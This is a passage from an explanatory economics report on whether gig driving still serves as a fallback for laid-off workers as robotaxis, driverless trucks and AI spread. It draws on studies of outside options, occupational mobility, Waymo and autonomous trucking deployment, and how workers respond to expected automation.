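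Those markdowns are calculated from theory and the measured elasticity, not from what Uber paid before and after a rival arrived. The experiments needed Uber's cooperation. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2021), in *Gender Differences in Labor Supply*, thanked Uber's Houston team for help and disclosed that Oehlsen had worked for the company. Nobody outside the research team reviewed that version beforehand, except to check for confidential data.

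A second ride-hailing app is an unusually close substitute for the first, so the same effect is probably weaker for an office clerk whose alternative is driving. But outside options affect pay in ordinary jobs too. *Outside Options in the Labour Market* (Caldwell and Danieli, 2024) used German data to estimate workers' options from the range of jobs that similar people held and how far they would have to commute. Differences in these options explained 20 percent of the gender gap in earnings. Most of the options were not fallback jobs, so the study does not show how much of a clerk's pay depends on having driving work to fall back on.

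### When everyone needs the same job

The worked example assumed that the fallback would still pay $30,000 if the risk of job loss doubled. That is reasonable if only one worker's prospects get worse. When many workers lose their jobs at once, they crowd into the remaining low-barrier jobs and bring down the pay or hours there. If the risk rises to 12 percent but crowding cuts fallback income to $20,000, the option is worth 3.5 percent of consumption, down from 4.2 percent at the lower risk. Fallback income would have to stay above about $21,200 for the higher risk to make the option more valuable.

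In Choi's model, a gig worker's income depends on personal productivity and equipment. It stays the same however many other people are doing gig work, even in the simulated recession, so the model probably overstates the "soft landing."

Gig workers react to competition. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, studied a market in which freelancers bid for jobs. When a bidder sees many applicants for similar jobs, their outside option is worse because they are less likely to get one of those jobs, so they have a reason to bid lower. Crowding can therefore lower pay even for the people who get the work.

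Abraham and colleagues found that newcomers also cut the incomes of existing taxi drivers in cities without a cap on taxis. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, identified an oversupply of drivers on the platform but acknowledged that reducing it could cost some drivers their work. Cities face the same trade-off when they limit entry.

Evidence on how well gig work holds up in a weak economy is mixed. Dao and Wilson (2026) found in *Alternative Insurance* that fewer people used disability benefits, Supplemental Security Income or food aid after Uber reached their area. The effect was smaller in weak local labor markets, and they concluded that gig work does not replace public programs against economy-wide risks. Fos and colleagues, by contrast, found stronger effects in struggling cities. In MIT Sloan's coverage of that study, MIT economist David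 Autor still hesitated to call gig work a safety net, citing the downturn then under way as an example.

Both studies may be right. A city can struggle while the national economy grows, and visitors and better-off residents may still pay for rides. The studies also measured different things. Someone who has just been laid off may drive for a few weeks instead of claiming unemployment benefits, whereas people usually apply for disability benefits after a longer period of difficulty.

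Surveys are unlikely to settle the question. *Effect of availability of gig work on reliance on government programs* (Wilson 2026) registers an experiment in which people imagine that their household has lost all its earned income, then rate how much they would rely on various sources of help. Only some of them see gig work on the list. Their answers can show whether people think of gig work as insurance. But people picturing one household's loss may not consider how many neighbors would be trying to drive for gig apps at the same time.

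Even in an ordinary year, gig work often fails to cover the basics. DoorDash, Lyft and Uber had more workers on food aid in 2025 than any other major employers, according to a Government Accountability Office report covered by Fortune (2026). Walmart and McDonald's topped the count in 2020. The 2025 ranking is based on the number of workers, not the rate, so it partly reflects how many people the apps have signed up. It is also compatible with Dao and Wilson's result, since driving may lift some households above the income limit for food aid and leave others below it.

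### Moving between jobs that face the same threat

Crowding would matter less if displaced workers could spread out across many occupations. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, estimated how easily they can. Fan placed 306 occupations on a three-dimensional map by how much cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill each requires. Workers can move more easily between occupations that are closer together on the map. To measure exposure, Fan had ChatGPT judge whether automation (robots, machinery and software that do not use AI) or AI could perform each of 19,200 work tasks.

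Fan then estimated how readily people move, using changes in wages and employment from 1980 to 2000. A standard model, which treats every pair of occupations as equally close substitutes, gives an elasticity of 3.12, so if pay in one occupation rises by 1 percent relative to the others, its relative employment rises by about 3 percent. Using the map, Fan finds an elasticity of about 4.8 between cognitive occupations but only 2.1 between manual ones, and 1.1 for moves that require a different kind of skill.

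Manual workers are therefore less mobile to begin with, and automation is concentrated in the jobs they could most easily enter. A production worker could switch to construction or transportation, but those occupations face similar automation. In Fan's example, a 30 percent drop in demand for heavily exposed manual work lowers wages by 13.5 percent, compared with 9 percent in the standard model.

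Moving to another occupation recovers only about 20 percent of the wage loss from automation, compared with 30 percent in the standard model. A worker earning $50,000 in one of the hardest-hit occupations, where relative pay falls by a third, would lose about $16,500. Moving would raise average pay from about $33,500 to $36,300, while the standard model would predict $37,800. These averages include people who never move. In the December version of Fan's paper, the drop from 30 to 20 percent reduces the gains from mobility by a third. The first version, circulated in April 2025, put the reduction at about 35 percent.

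Fan estimates a recovery of about 27 percent for AI, because cognitive skills transfer more easily between jobs. The 20 percent estimate is a better guide for robotaxis and warehouse robots, even though they rely on AI, because they would displace people from manual jobs and Fan's AI measure mainly covers office and professional work.

Fan also examines automation and AI separately, but a data analyst might lose a job to AI in the same year that robotaxis arrive in their city. Neither the 20 nor the 27 percent estimate covers both happening at once, so the true recovery could be lower.

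The speed of automation also affects how much workers recover by moving between occupations. In a version of the model that follows workers over time, automation since 1985 arrived slowly enough that shifts in employment absorbed about two thirds of the change in demand, and the rest showed up in wages. Moving offset about half of the wage losses, more than in the simpler version, because workers get new chances to find an occupation that suits them. Fan then supposed that AI would reach the same scale by 2030. Shifts in employment would at first absorb less than a third of the change in demand, and moving would recover only about a third of the wage losses during the transition.

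These are simulations, but Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) studied the earnings of actual workers in *Technology and Labor Displacement*. They compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to identify technologies that replace labor, then followed workers in US administrative records. Exposure to those technologies lowered earnings in both blue-collar and white-collar jobs, and at all ages, so a worker who leaves one affected occupation can easily end up in another.

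### Automating the fallback is not the reverse of creating it

Riders lose a service when a gig platform closes, but they keep it, and may pay less for it, when a robotaxi company replaces its drivers. We therefore can't simply reverse Choi's comparison and conclude that automating gig work would raise unemployment from 4.2 to 5.0 percent and lower welfare by 0.33 percent.

Choi's model leaves out that gain because gig workers and firms produce the same good in it, so rides have no separate price. The gain could be as large as the loss. If a household spends 1 percent of its budget on rides and deliveries and their price falls by a third, it saves about 0.33 percent of its spending, the same as Choi's average gain from gig work. Prices might fall by less, particularly if one company dominates the market.

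The people who save are often not the people who lose their protection. A business traveler who takes taxis every week would save a good deal and was unlikely ever to need a driving job. An unemployed person without benefits who can seldom afford a taxi would lose the most and save almost nothing. Similarly, Fan treats the general productivity gain from a new technology as raising pay by the same proportion in every occupation, while the loss of demand falls on particular ones.

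Losing gig work to automation would reverse some of the costs of gig work. With a worse outside option, workers would earn lower wages, and firms would have a reason to post more vacancies. But people could benefit from those vacancies only if AI was not also reducing the need for staff in those jobs. A technology that automated driving and office work at the same time would make workers more likely to need a fallback while removing one, as in the worked example, where the loss is 10.8 percent.

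Choi also averages the welfare gain over people as they were before gig work existed, when nobody depended on it. Automation, by contrast, would remove gig work from a labor force in which 5.7 percent already rely on it as their main income. In the Federal Reserve surveys, 37 percent of these people had made $15,000 or less in the past year, and 41 percent said a lender had turned them down. Many of them could not borrow to get through a search for other work, and the average worker in Choi's model has saved less because gig work was available.

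## Which fallback jobs is AI taking over, and how far has it got?

AI has gone furthest in ride-hailing, where driverless cars now carry paying passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas. Heavy trucking is years behind. In mid-2026 the two leading companies had only about 40 trucks hauling freight with nobody aboard. Delivery companies, warehouses and shops still employ millions of people. Office and customer-service work is the hardest to track, because a company can hand part of a clerk's job to software without announcing it.

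### Robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It had about 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October 2026 (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Waymo now opens new cities within weeks. In early September it began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa after tens of thousands had signed up (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By October 14 anyone in San Diego or Tampa could download the app and hail a car (Waymo 2026, *From the road*). Two weeks later the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

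About 70 percent of the cars are still in three areas. Bloomberg's estimates, cited in Herger's (2026) *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Nashville, where the laid-off publicist Shawn Carnes drives, had more than 100, Houston just over 50 and Denver a few dozen.

The best figures on rides come from California, where Waymo reports to the Public Utilities Commission. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was 50 percent more than a year earlier, but only 8 percent above the previous weekly peak in April. Ridership had dipped over the summer, after Waymo took its cars off the freeways for more than two months.

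If Bloomberg's fleet estimates are about right, each Waymo car in California was giving roughly 170 rides a week. A full-time human driver might manage 80 to 100. On that assumption, Waymo's California rides in September equaled the work of 3,600 to 4,500 full-time drivers, though that work would be spread over many more part-timers. Drivers did not lose all of that work, since some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home.

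Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report that cited people familiar with the plans (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At the California rate of rides per car, 20,000 cars would give about 3.4 million rides a week, the work of 34,000 to 43,000 full-time drivers. The 2026 target looks ambitious because the fleet would have to almost double in about ten weeks.

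Waymo has competitors, but none as large in the United States. Tesla runs a robotaxi service in Austin. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, by the company's count. In October 2026, Herger described Waymo as still planning to enter ten other countries, including Japan, Germany and England, where it has chosen London as its first city.

### What has happened to drivers' pay

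Gridwise, which collects earnings data from gig drivers, has published the most detailed figures on pay in robotaxi cities. Its 2025 figures showed hourly pay falling in those cities. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports more favorable results for the two years from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, and compares Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with the rest of the country.

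The main change was in the platform fee, the part of each fare that Uber or Lyft keeps. In the five cities, the median fee fell from $2.61 to $2.25 a trip, while elsewhere it rose by 19 percent to $3.54. Drivers' incentive pay in the five cities fell from 41 to 18 cents a trip, but their bonuses rose from 50 cents to $1.43, so the two together went up by 70 cents.

The biggest shift was in San Francisco, where riders paid a median of $16.95 in both periods, but the platform's fee dropped from $3.10 to $1.64 and drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter. If the whole fee cut had gone to drivers, it would have raised their pay per trip by about a tenth. The rest of the increase would have to come from bonuses or more trips.

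The pattern across cities gives little support to the idea that competition for riders explains the change. Under that explanation, Uber may have cut its own share of fares to pay drivers more, because raising fares would have led some passengers to switch to Waymo.

| Metropolitan area | Estimated Waymo cars, September 2026 | Change in platform fee rate, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | more than 1,200 | −46.3% |
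| Los Angeles | more than 900 | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | more than 500 | −12.9% |
| Austin | more than 300 | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | more than 200 | −28.7% |

Outside San Francisco, fees fell most in the cities with the fewest robotaxis. They barely changed in Los Angeles, which has the second-largest fleet. Austin and Atlanta are unusual because passengers there hail Waymo's cars through Uber, so Uber earns money from those robotaxis while competing with other companies' cars. Gridwise cautions that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each market, and the 2025 figures have the same limitation.

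The two sets of figures may not conflict. A driver who earns 5 percent less an hour and works 22 percent more hours takes home 16 percent more a quarter. Average quarterly earnings can also rise if people who drove only a few evenings a week quit first, even if none of the remaining drivers earns more.

That second possibility matters for insurance. Someone who is laid off, looks at the app and decides that driving no longer pays will never appear in data on drivers. A better test would follow laid-off workers in cities that robotaxis entered at different times, much as Abraham and colleagues did with tax records when Uber was spreading. Researchers would need to count both the drivers who quit and the displaced workers who never started.

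Higher pay for a smaller group of regular drivers would help them but would not make the work a better fallback. A platform that uses both robotaxis and human drivers will probably give the robotaxis the steady daytime trips and call on people at busy times, since it doesn't have to pay human drivers when demand is low. Weekend and rush-hour driving could then remain a source of extra income for years, but it would become harder to earn a full-time living from driving as Carnes did.

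### Trucks with nobody aboard

Counts of driverless trucks can mislead, because a truck with nobody behind the wheel may still have an observer in the cab. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, the maker of Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). A truck that carries an observer for the whole route saves little labor.

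Aurora has since bought trucks from another manufacturer, International, so that it can run them without the observer a partner has requested, according to its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). In late July 2026 it had 25 trucks operating, only a handful of them from International. Kodiak AI had its system in 35 driverless trucks owned by Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, the oil region of west Texas and New Mexico. Kodiak AI (2025) had reported 10 such trucks nine months earlier.

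| Company | In operation | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 25 trucks in July 2026, a handful of them the new model | 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 |
| Kodiak | 35 trucks in the Permian Basin in June 2026; Dallas–Houston runs with an observer | Observer removed from Dallas–Houston by the end of 2026 |
| Volvo | Freight service in Texas using Aurora's system, with a person aboard | Driverless runs from the first quarter of 2027 |

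Kodiak's figures come from Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Aurora's target and Volvo's date come from Aurora (2026), and FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) covered the start of Volvo's service. Gatik, a smaller company, works on short fixed routes between warehouses and stores. In 2021, it removed the driver from one route for Walmart in Arkansas.

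The two leading fleets do different work. Kodiak's Permian trucks haul sand for oil wells, partly on private roads, and a photograph published with Knutsson (2026), *Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs*, shows a truck on one of these roads. Aurora's trucks run on public highways and had covered 440,000 miles on ten routes across the southern United States by June 2026, according to Paxton (2026), *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. The longest of Aurora's early routes was the 600-mile trip from Fort Worth to El Paso, described in FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* (2025). At 55 miles an hour, that trip takes about 11 hours, the most that federal rules let a human drive before a long rest. A driverless truck can start the return trip without that rest.

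Highway driving is harder to automate than it looks, because a loaded truck at highway speed needs a long distance to stop and a broken-down one may block several lanes. Paxton lists several companies that tried and failed, including TuSimple, Embark and Starsky Robotics, while Waymo and Uber gave up their truck projects. Rules were another obstacle, since a freight route may cross several states, each with its own law, whereas a robotaxi company can settle in one friendly city, as Waymo did in Phoenix. *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026) describes how these barriers are coming down. Federal regulators now allow flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles that a driver would set out on the road, and California has opened its roads to testing. Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to get permits there, although the Teamsters union is suing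 the state over the rules, as Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*.

Trucking may be getting better as a fallback for people who can get into it. Fong reports a shortage of drivers and recent wage increases, after the government cracked down on commercial licenses for foreign nationals and put more emphasis on English. The same measures shut some immigrants out of the work.

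### How many trucking jobs are at risk

In December 2016 a White House report on AI and the economy estimated that automation threatened 80 to 100 percent of heavy truck drivers' jobs, or about 1.3 to 1.7 million. In *Driverless?* (2018), the sociologist Steve Viscelli put the number much lower, at about 294,000 long-distance jobs. He assumed that autonomous trucks would drive the highway between hubs near the exits and people would do the city driving at each end. He therefore counted only drivers on long routes who do little besides drive, and left out local drivers and those who handle difficult loads. He also expected new local jobs, perhaps as many as were lost, but with lower pay and worse conditions.

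Eight years later, Viscelli's estimate is still useful as a rough guide to the size of the first wave. The consulting firm McKinsey projects that 13 percent of heavy trucks on American roads will be self-driving by 2035, as TribLive reported in November 2025. Applied to today's 2.06 million heavy truck drivers, that would be about 270,000 jobs, close to his number. The two figures don't independently confirm each other, because Viscelli counted drivers and McKinsey counted trucks. A truck that can run most of the day and night may also do the work of two or three drivers, which would make the loss larger.

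At the current pace, the job losses would be hardly noticeable. Aurora's supplier Roush expected to be producing trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year in October 2026. If each truck replaced three drivers, that would remove 3,000 jobs a year, little more than 1 percent of the yearly driver openings projected by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Companies could absorb that by not replacing some of the drivers who retire.

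But reduced hiring hurts workers who need a fallback job. A displaced machinist with a new commercial license needs an opening, and new license holders often start in long-haul work because experienced drivers prefer routes that get them home at night. Highway automation would therefore affect entry-level jobs first. Total employment could hold steady as older drivers moved to local routes, while newcomers found fewer places to start. The number of newly licensed drivers who find work would thus be a better early warning than the total number of truckers.

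### Delivery, warehouses and shops

Delivery takes more than driving, because somebody has to carry the package from the curb to the door. A driverless van could still reduce the number of workers, for example if one person sorted and carried parcels while the van drove itself, so that each worker finished more stops. Someone without a license or an insured car could also work on such a van, which would make delivery easier to enter even as the number of jobs fell.

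Automation can reduce the number of warehouse jobs without layoffs. In October 2025, Karen Weise reported in The New York Times that Amazon's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 whom it would otherwise have needed. Amazon responded that the internal documents behind the report gave an incomplete picture of its plans. The documents describe plans rather than deployments, but they show how a large employer thinks about automation. Such a plan leaves current workers in their jobs but reduces openings for future applicants, including anyone who loses work elsewhere and expects the warehouse to be hiring.

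Automation is further along at some ports because vehicles there stay inside a fenced site. Paxton describes Westwell, a Shanghai company that builds autonomous trucks for ports.

Shops and restaurants are likely to keep the most openings, partly because cashiers do many different tasks. A store that moves checkout to machines still needs people to restock shelves, clean and deal with angry customers. But cashiers, retail salespeople and fast food workers together outnumber heavy truck drivers about five to one, so a small percentage cut in their hiring would eliminate more openings than driverless trucks are likely to in the next few years. A worker who has to take a fast food job instead of a trucking job earns only about half as much.

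### Offices and call centers

People without degrees also fall back on desk jobs, such as answering customers' calls, entering data or working as a receptionist. These jobs suit people whose health rules out lifting or driving. Software can take over parts of this work without new vehicles, permits or mapped routes, so automation could spread faster here than in driving.

Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026) counted more than 15 million workers without four-year degrees in jobs highly exposed to AI in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, a study by the Brookings Institution and the nonprofit Opportunity@Work. Route Fifty's *Report warns of AI’s impact on non-college grads’ careers* (2026) puts the number at 15.6 million, including clerical and customer service workers. That is about 22 percent of the 70 million people whom the researchers call "skilled through alternative routes".

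Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not what employers have done with it, so the 15.6 million figure is not a forecast of layoffs. A worker in an exposed job may become more productive and keep it, or the employer may need half as many people.

Nearly 11 million of the 15.6 million are in gateway jobs, which teach skills valued in better-paid work. Almost half of the routes from gateway jobs to higher-paid ones are exposed to AI, according to Heck and colleagues. Heck told the Senate committee that AI can disrupt these routes even without displacing workers. For example, a customer service center might use software to answer routine questions about passwords and deliveries, leaving the hard complaints to staff. Nobody is dismissed, but beginners used to learn on the routine calls, so the center may now hire only people who can already handle the hard ones.

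Gateway jobs are also relatively open to newcomers, and Opportunity@Work's *Advancing STAR Mobility in the AI Economy* describes them as accessible entry points from lower-wage work. In a case like the customer service center, the same change would make it harder both to move up and to find work after a layoff, because an employer that wants experience no longer hires someone from a closed factory. Mark Muro, who co-wrote the Brookings study, told Work Shift for its article *AI Won't Just Disrupt Jobs, It'll Disrupt Mobility* that employers would also suffer if these routes into work and better jobs broke down.

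Many office workers who lost their jobs to AI would try driving, delivery or warehouse work, which would increase competition for those jobs. If just 2 percent of the 15.6 million workers in exposed desk jobs lost them in a year, that would be about 312,000 people, more than all the openings projected for heavy truck drivers.

### Why driving jobs may shrink slowly at first

Robotaxi fleets can grow for some time without reducing the number of human drivers, as long as they add rides no faster than the whole market does. In a city with a million ride-hailing trips a week and 10 percent annual growth, robotaxis could add 100,000 weekly trips over a year without human drivers losing any. In California, Waymo added about 119,000 weekly rides between September 2025 and September 2026. If its fleet grows fivefold by the end of 2027, as planned, it would add far more, and few cities' ride-hailing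 markets could grow fast enough to match. Lower fares could delay the point when human drivers start losing trips by attracting more passengers, as Uber's early prices did.

The need for human drivers at each end of a truck route also protects some work, but self-driving trucks are starting to cover those stretches too. Aurora's trucks already drive 7 miles of ordinary streets between the highway and its Houston terminal. Kodiak's trucks drive the surface streets at both ends of the Dallas–Houston run, though still with an observer aboard. The local jobs in Viscelli's scenario depend on trucks stopping at a hub by the highway exit, so they become less secure each time a company extends a route to a customer's loading dock.

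Driverless vehicles also still need people to help them remotely. They operate at what engineers call Level 4, meaning the system does all the driving within a limited area and can call for remote assistance when it gets stuck. Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides. That is about 1,760 times a day, across some 44,000 rides. If helping took three minutes each time, the work would add up to 88 hours a day, or 11 eight-hour shifts. Even at ten minutes each time, it would fill only 37 shifts. Waymo also needs extra remote staff for busy moments and other people to clean and charge the cars, but remote support can't provide nearly as many jobs as driving.

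The number of vehicles may limit robotaxi expansion more. The cars are expensive, and Waymo has to buy them, equip them and keep them busy. It recently raised $5 billion in debt to expand. In the third quarter, its cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Hubbard suggests, among other possible reasons, that the fleet may have grown faster than demand.

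Once demand catches up with its spare capacity, Waymo can carry more passengers without adding cars. If the share of its miles with a passenger returned to the earlier 58 percent, the same cars driving the same total distance would cover about 11 percent more passenger-carrying miles. Some of those extra trips would come from human drivers.

A recession could end the slow phase abruptly. A company that owns its driverless cars has already paid for them, and each extra trip costs it little more than electricity and cleaning. When fewer people take rides, it therefore has good reason to cut fares and keep the cars running. A human driver has to cover fuel and earn a living from the same fare, so drivers would probably bear most of the drop in trips, just as laid-off workers were signing up to drive.

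## How do workers behave when they expect their occupation to be automated?

Few American truckers had lost their jobs to automation by mid-2026, when only about 40 driverless trucks were hauling freight. But someone who gets a commercial license today may need the work for twenty years and has to guess whether it will last that long. An occupation can become a weaker fallback before a machine replaces anyone in it, because people consider its future when deciding whether to enter.

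### Who enters a threatened occupation

Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, built a model of this decision. People in the model work for two periods, one when young and one when old. Each person has a minimum wage, d, at which the occupation is just as attractive as their other options. A young person enters if

(w₁ − d) + δ(E[w₂] − d) > 0.

Here w₁ is the wage now, E[w₂] is the wage the person expects in the second period, and δ is the weight they put on the future. The wage falls as more people enter. The occupation then goes through three stages:

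1. **No threat.** Everyone expects demand for workers to stay the same.
2. **Dread.** People learn that a technology may arrive and cut demand, but not when. Fewer young people are willing to enter at any given wage, so employment falls and pay rises. The economists call the extra pay an obsolescence rent.
3. **Aftermath.** The technology arrives, and both employment and pay fall. Pay drops furthest at first, because the occupation still contains people who entered earlier and cannot leave.

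Pay is therefore highest when the occupation's future is most doubtful. The extra pay attracts older people more than younger ones. Suppose a job pays $55,000 before the threat and $58,000 during the dread stage, with an even chance of staying there or falling to $40,000 in the second period. Ignoring discounting, a young person who can't switch jobs later expects an average of $53,500 a year, less than the job paid before the threat. An older person with one period left to work gets $58,000. In the model, if enough people can change jobs in later life, the occupation may end up with more older workers than before the threat.

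### Horse teams and motor trucks

Cavounidis and colleagues tested these predictions on teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. Thomas Edison predicted in 1895 that motors would take over city carriages and trucks, but for years nobody knew when trucks would become cheap and reliable enough to do so. Trucks proved workable in the First World War, and surplus military trucks then flooded the civilian market. The economists place the dread stage between about 1910 and 1919.

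| Year | Male teamsters | Share of employed men | Registered motor trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 421,983 | 1.38% | about 10,000 |
| 1920 | 350,657 | 1.07% | just over 1 million |
| 1930 | 177,815 | 0.47% | about 3.5 million (1929) |

A preliminary draft, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2022), *Obsolescence Rents*, gave quite different teamster counts of 480,135, 383,787 and 123,180. The later version uses complete census records instead of samples and identifies teamsters differently. It puts the drop during the 1920s at 49 percent, compared with 68 percent in the draft, but both versions show a modest decline followed by a steep one.

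The wage evidence also fits the model, though less securely. It comes from union pay scales in five cities, which the economists compared with pay in similar trades. By 1919 teamsters' relative pay was 8.1 percent above its 1913 to 1916 level, though the rise was only marginally significant. It then fell 19.8 percent in a single year. The rise began only in 1917, the year the United States entered the war. Cavounidis and colleagues doubt that wartime freight explains it, since rail tonnage was almost flat from 1916 to 1920, but the war could have affected teamsters' pay in other ways.

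The evidence on age is stronger. Census records linked for the same men show who joined the occupation and who left. Men who were 20 in 1910 became teamsters over the next decade at about 66 percent of the rate for men who were 20 in 1900. The oldest men became teamsters at a higher rate than before and were more likely to stay. Any occupation that stops recruiting will age, but that wouldn't explain why older men joined at a higher rate. General laborers, the comparison group, showed no similar pattern of entry and exit.

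When teamster work collapsed, younger teamsters found it easier to move into driving trucks and tractors. Among teamsters who left for other work during the 1920s, 12.8 percent of those aged 26 to 35 in 1930 were driving trucks or tractors, compared with 4.9 percent of those aged 56 to 65. About a quarter of the older group had become general laborers.

### Signs of dread today

Cavounidis and colleagues looked for the same pattern in recent data, using 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation. They focused on 152 occupations that had been growing and had not since lost a large share of their jobs. From 2005 to 2019, employment grew about 2 percent a year more slowly in an occupation certain to be computerized than in one with no risk. Weekly earnings rose about 3 percent more over the whole period, and the workforce aged about nine months more. If employers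 had simply needed fewer people, pay should have fallen. The combination suggests that workers were staying away, although the effect on pay is small.

For truckers, the economists found mixed evidence on pay and total employment but a clear change in the age of new drivers. Between 2005–06 and 2015–18, men aged 30 to 45 became much less likely to start driving trucks, compared with similar occupations at low risk of automation. Older men, except those close to retirement, became more likely to start. Contrary to the model's prediction, entry among men under 30 fell only slightly more than in the other occupations.

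High pay can therefore mislead someone choosing a fallback job. Kevin Lang, one of the economists, said in an NPR interview carried by WGBH (2024) that people assume an occupation "must be doing well" because it pays well. The recent rise in truckers' pay isn't clear evidence either way, since Fong linked it to the crackdown on commercial licenses for foreign nationals.

As a finance doctoral student at the University of Washington, Danial Salman looked for a more direct response to automation in California's records of commercial driver's licenses. Salman (2025), *End of the Road?*, was presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, and the newest version is a chapter of Salman (2026), *Essays in Household Finance*. The paper compares zip codes where Waymo had begun carrying the public with zip codes in the same county that Waymo never served. Robotaxis don't haul freight,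 but seeing them every day might convince people that driverless trucks are coming.

After Waymo arrived, the share of licenses that were Class A, the kind required for tractor-trailers, fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point, a large drop relative to the 2.8 percent average across California zip codes. Fear of automation may not explain all of it. Waymo chooses where to operate, and Salman acknowledges that those neighborhoods may have been changing in ways that also affected residents' job prospects. The records also count drivers where they live, so a trucker who moved to a cheaper suburb in another zip code would look like a loss even if still driving.

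To get around this problem, Salman turned to New York State, which had no robotaxi service. Salman used data on Facebook friendships to measure how closely each zip code was connected to the parts of Phoenix and San Francisco where Waymo operated. The outcome was the share of licenses issued in each zip code that were Class A.

| Test in New York | Result |
|---|---|
| Class A licenses, all ages | Share 0.23 points lower for each standard deviation of extra exposure, or 9% of the average |
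| Class A licenses, drivers aged 42 and under | Share 0.41 points lower |
| Class B licenses, for buses and smaller trucks | No clear effect once fixed differences between zip codes are taken into account |
| Ties to similar places without robotaxis | No statistically significant effect |

The last two results make it less likely that the drop came from a general decline in driving or from having friends in prosperous cities. Some doubt remains, because the zip codes with stronger ties to Waymo's cities also had higher earnings and more graduates, and because the sharpest drop followed the San Francisco launch in 2021, when the pandemic was still disrupting work. Salman's data also mix first-time licenses with renewals, so they can't show exactly how much of the drop came from newcomers staying away.

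The version presented at the meeting extrapolated the New York result to about 180,000 fewer drivers nationally, but the 2026 version leaves that figure out. A comparison of neighboring areas is a poor basis for a national total because a trucking company that gets fewer applicants in one town can raise its pay and recruit in another.

Drivers who remained in the occupation seem to have worked and earned more. In a national survey that groups truckers with delivery drivers, each standard deviation of higher exposure was associated with about 1 percent more hours and 3 percent higher real earnings. This pattern is consistent with an obsolescence rent, though Salman notes that worried drivers may also be working longer to build up savings.

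### Why worried drivers invest more

*How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation* (Shoag, Strain and Veuger 2021) reports a 2019 survey of long-haul drivers recruited at three truck stops in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Texas. About 44 percent of those who answered were very or somewhat worried about driverless vehicles. The most concerned drivers were also the most likely to say they would invest further in driving, either by buying their own truck or by seeking an endorsement, an addition to the license that allows work such as hauling hazardous materials. If fear of automation keeps people out of trucking, worried drivers might have been expected to plan to leave instead.

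Shoag and colleagues explain this as an arms race. Suppose two drivers compete for work worth 3 units in total, and an endorsement costs 1. If neither gets one, they split the work and receive 1.5 each. If only one does, that driver takes all the work and keeps 2 after the cost, while the other gets nothing. Each driver does better with an endorsement whatever the other does, so both get one, split the work and end up with 0.5 each. The endorsements help individual drivers compete but create no extra jobs.

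The survey also suggests that some drivers saw no affordable way out. Half thought a single community college course cost more than $600, but the average cost after financial aid was close to zero. Among drivers who thought college was cheap, worry was no longer associated with greater investment in trucking. But drivers who already planned to leave had a reason to look up tuition, so their plans could explain why they knew it was cheap. Only 123 drivers answered any of the main questionnaire, and they reported their intentions, not what they did.

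Even accurate information might not persuade them. Shoag and colleagues estimated the present value of future earnings for drivers aged 35 and 55, using a 5 percent discount rate.

| Present value of future earnings | Age 35 | Age 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in trucking and keep the job | $718,700 | $509,000 |
| Other work with a high school diploma | $461,700 | $301,500 |
| Other work with some college or an associate's degree | $580,800 | $363,300 |

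Suppose half of all trucking jobs vanish and a driver spends $5,000 on endorsements for an even chance of keeping one. If drivers who lose their jobs take ordinary high school graduates' work, staying in trucking is worth about $585,000 at age 35, barely more than going to college for free. At 55, it is worth about $400,000, which is $37,000 more than college. If truckers' pay stopped growing, the 35-year-old would do better to retrain, but the 55-year-old would still do better to stay.

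These findings are compatible with those of Salman and of Cavounidis and colleagues because the studies concern people at different points in their careers. The truck-stop survey reached only people who were still driving, so it missed anyone who had already quit or decided never to start. More than a third of its respondents had never worked in another industry, and leaving would have meant giving up experience they couldn't easily use elsewhere.

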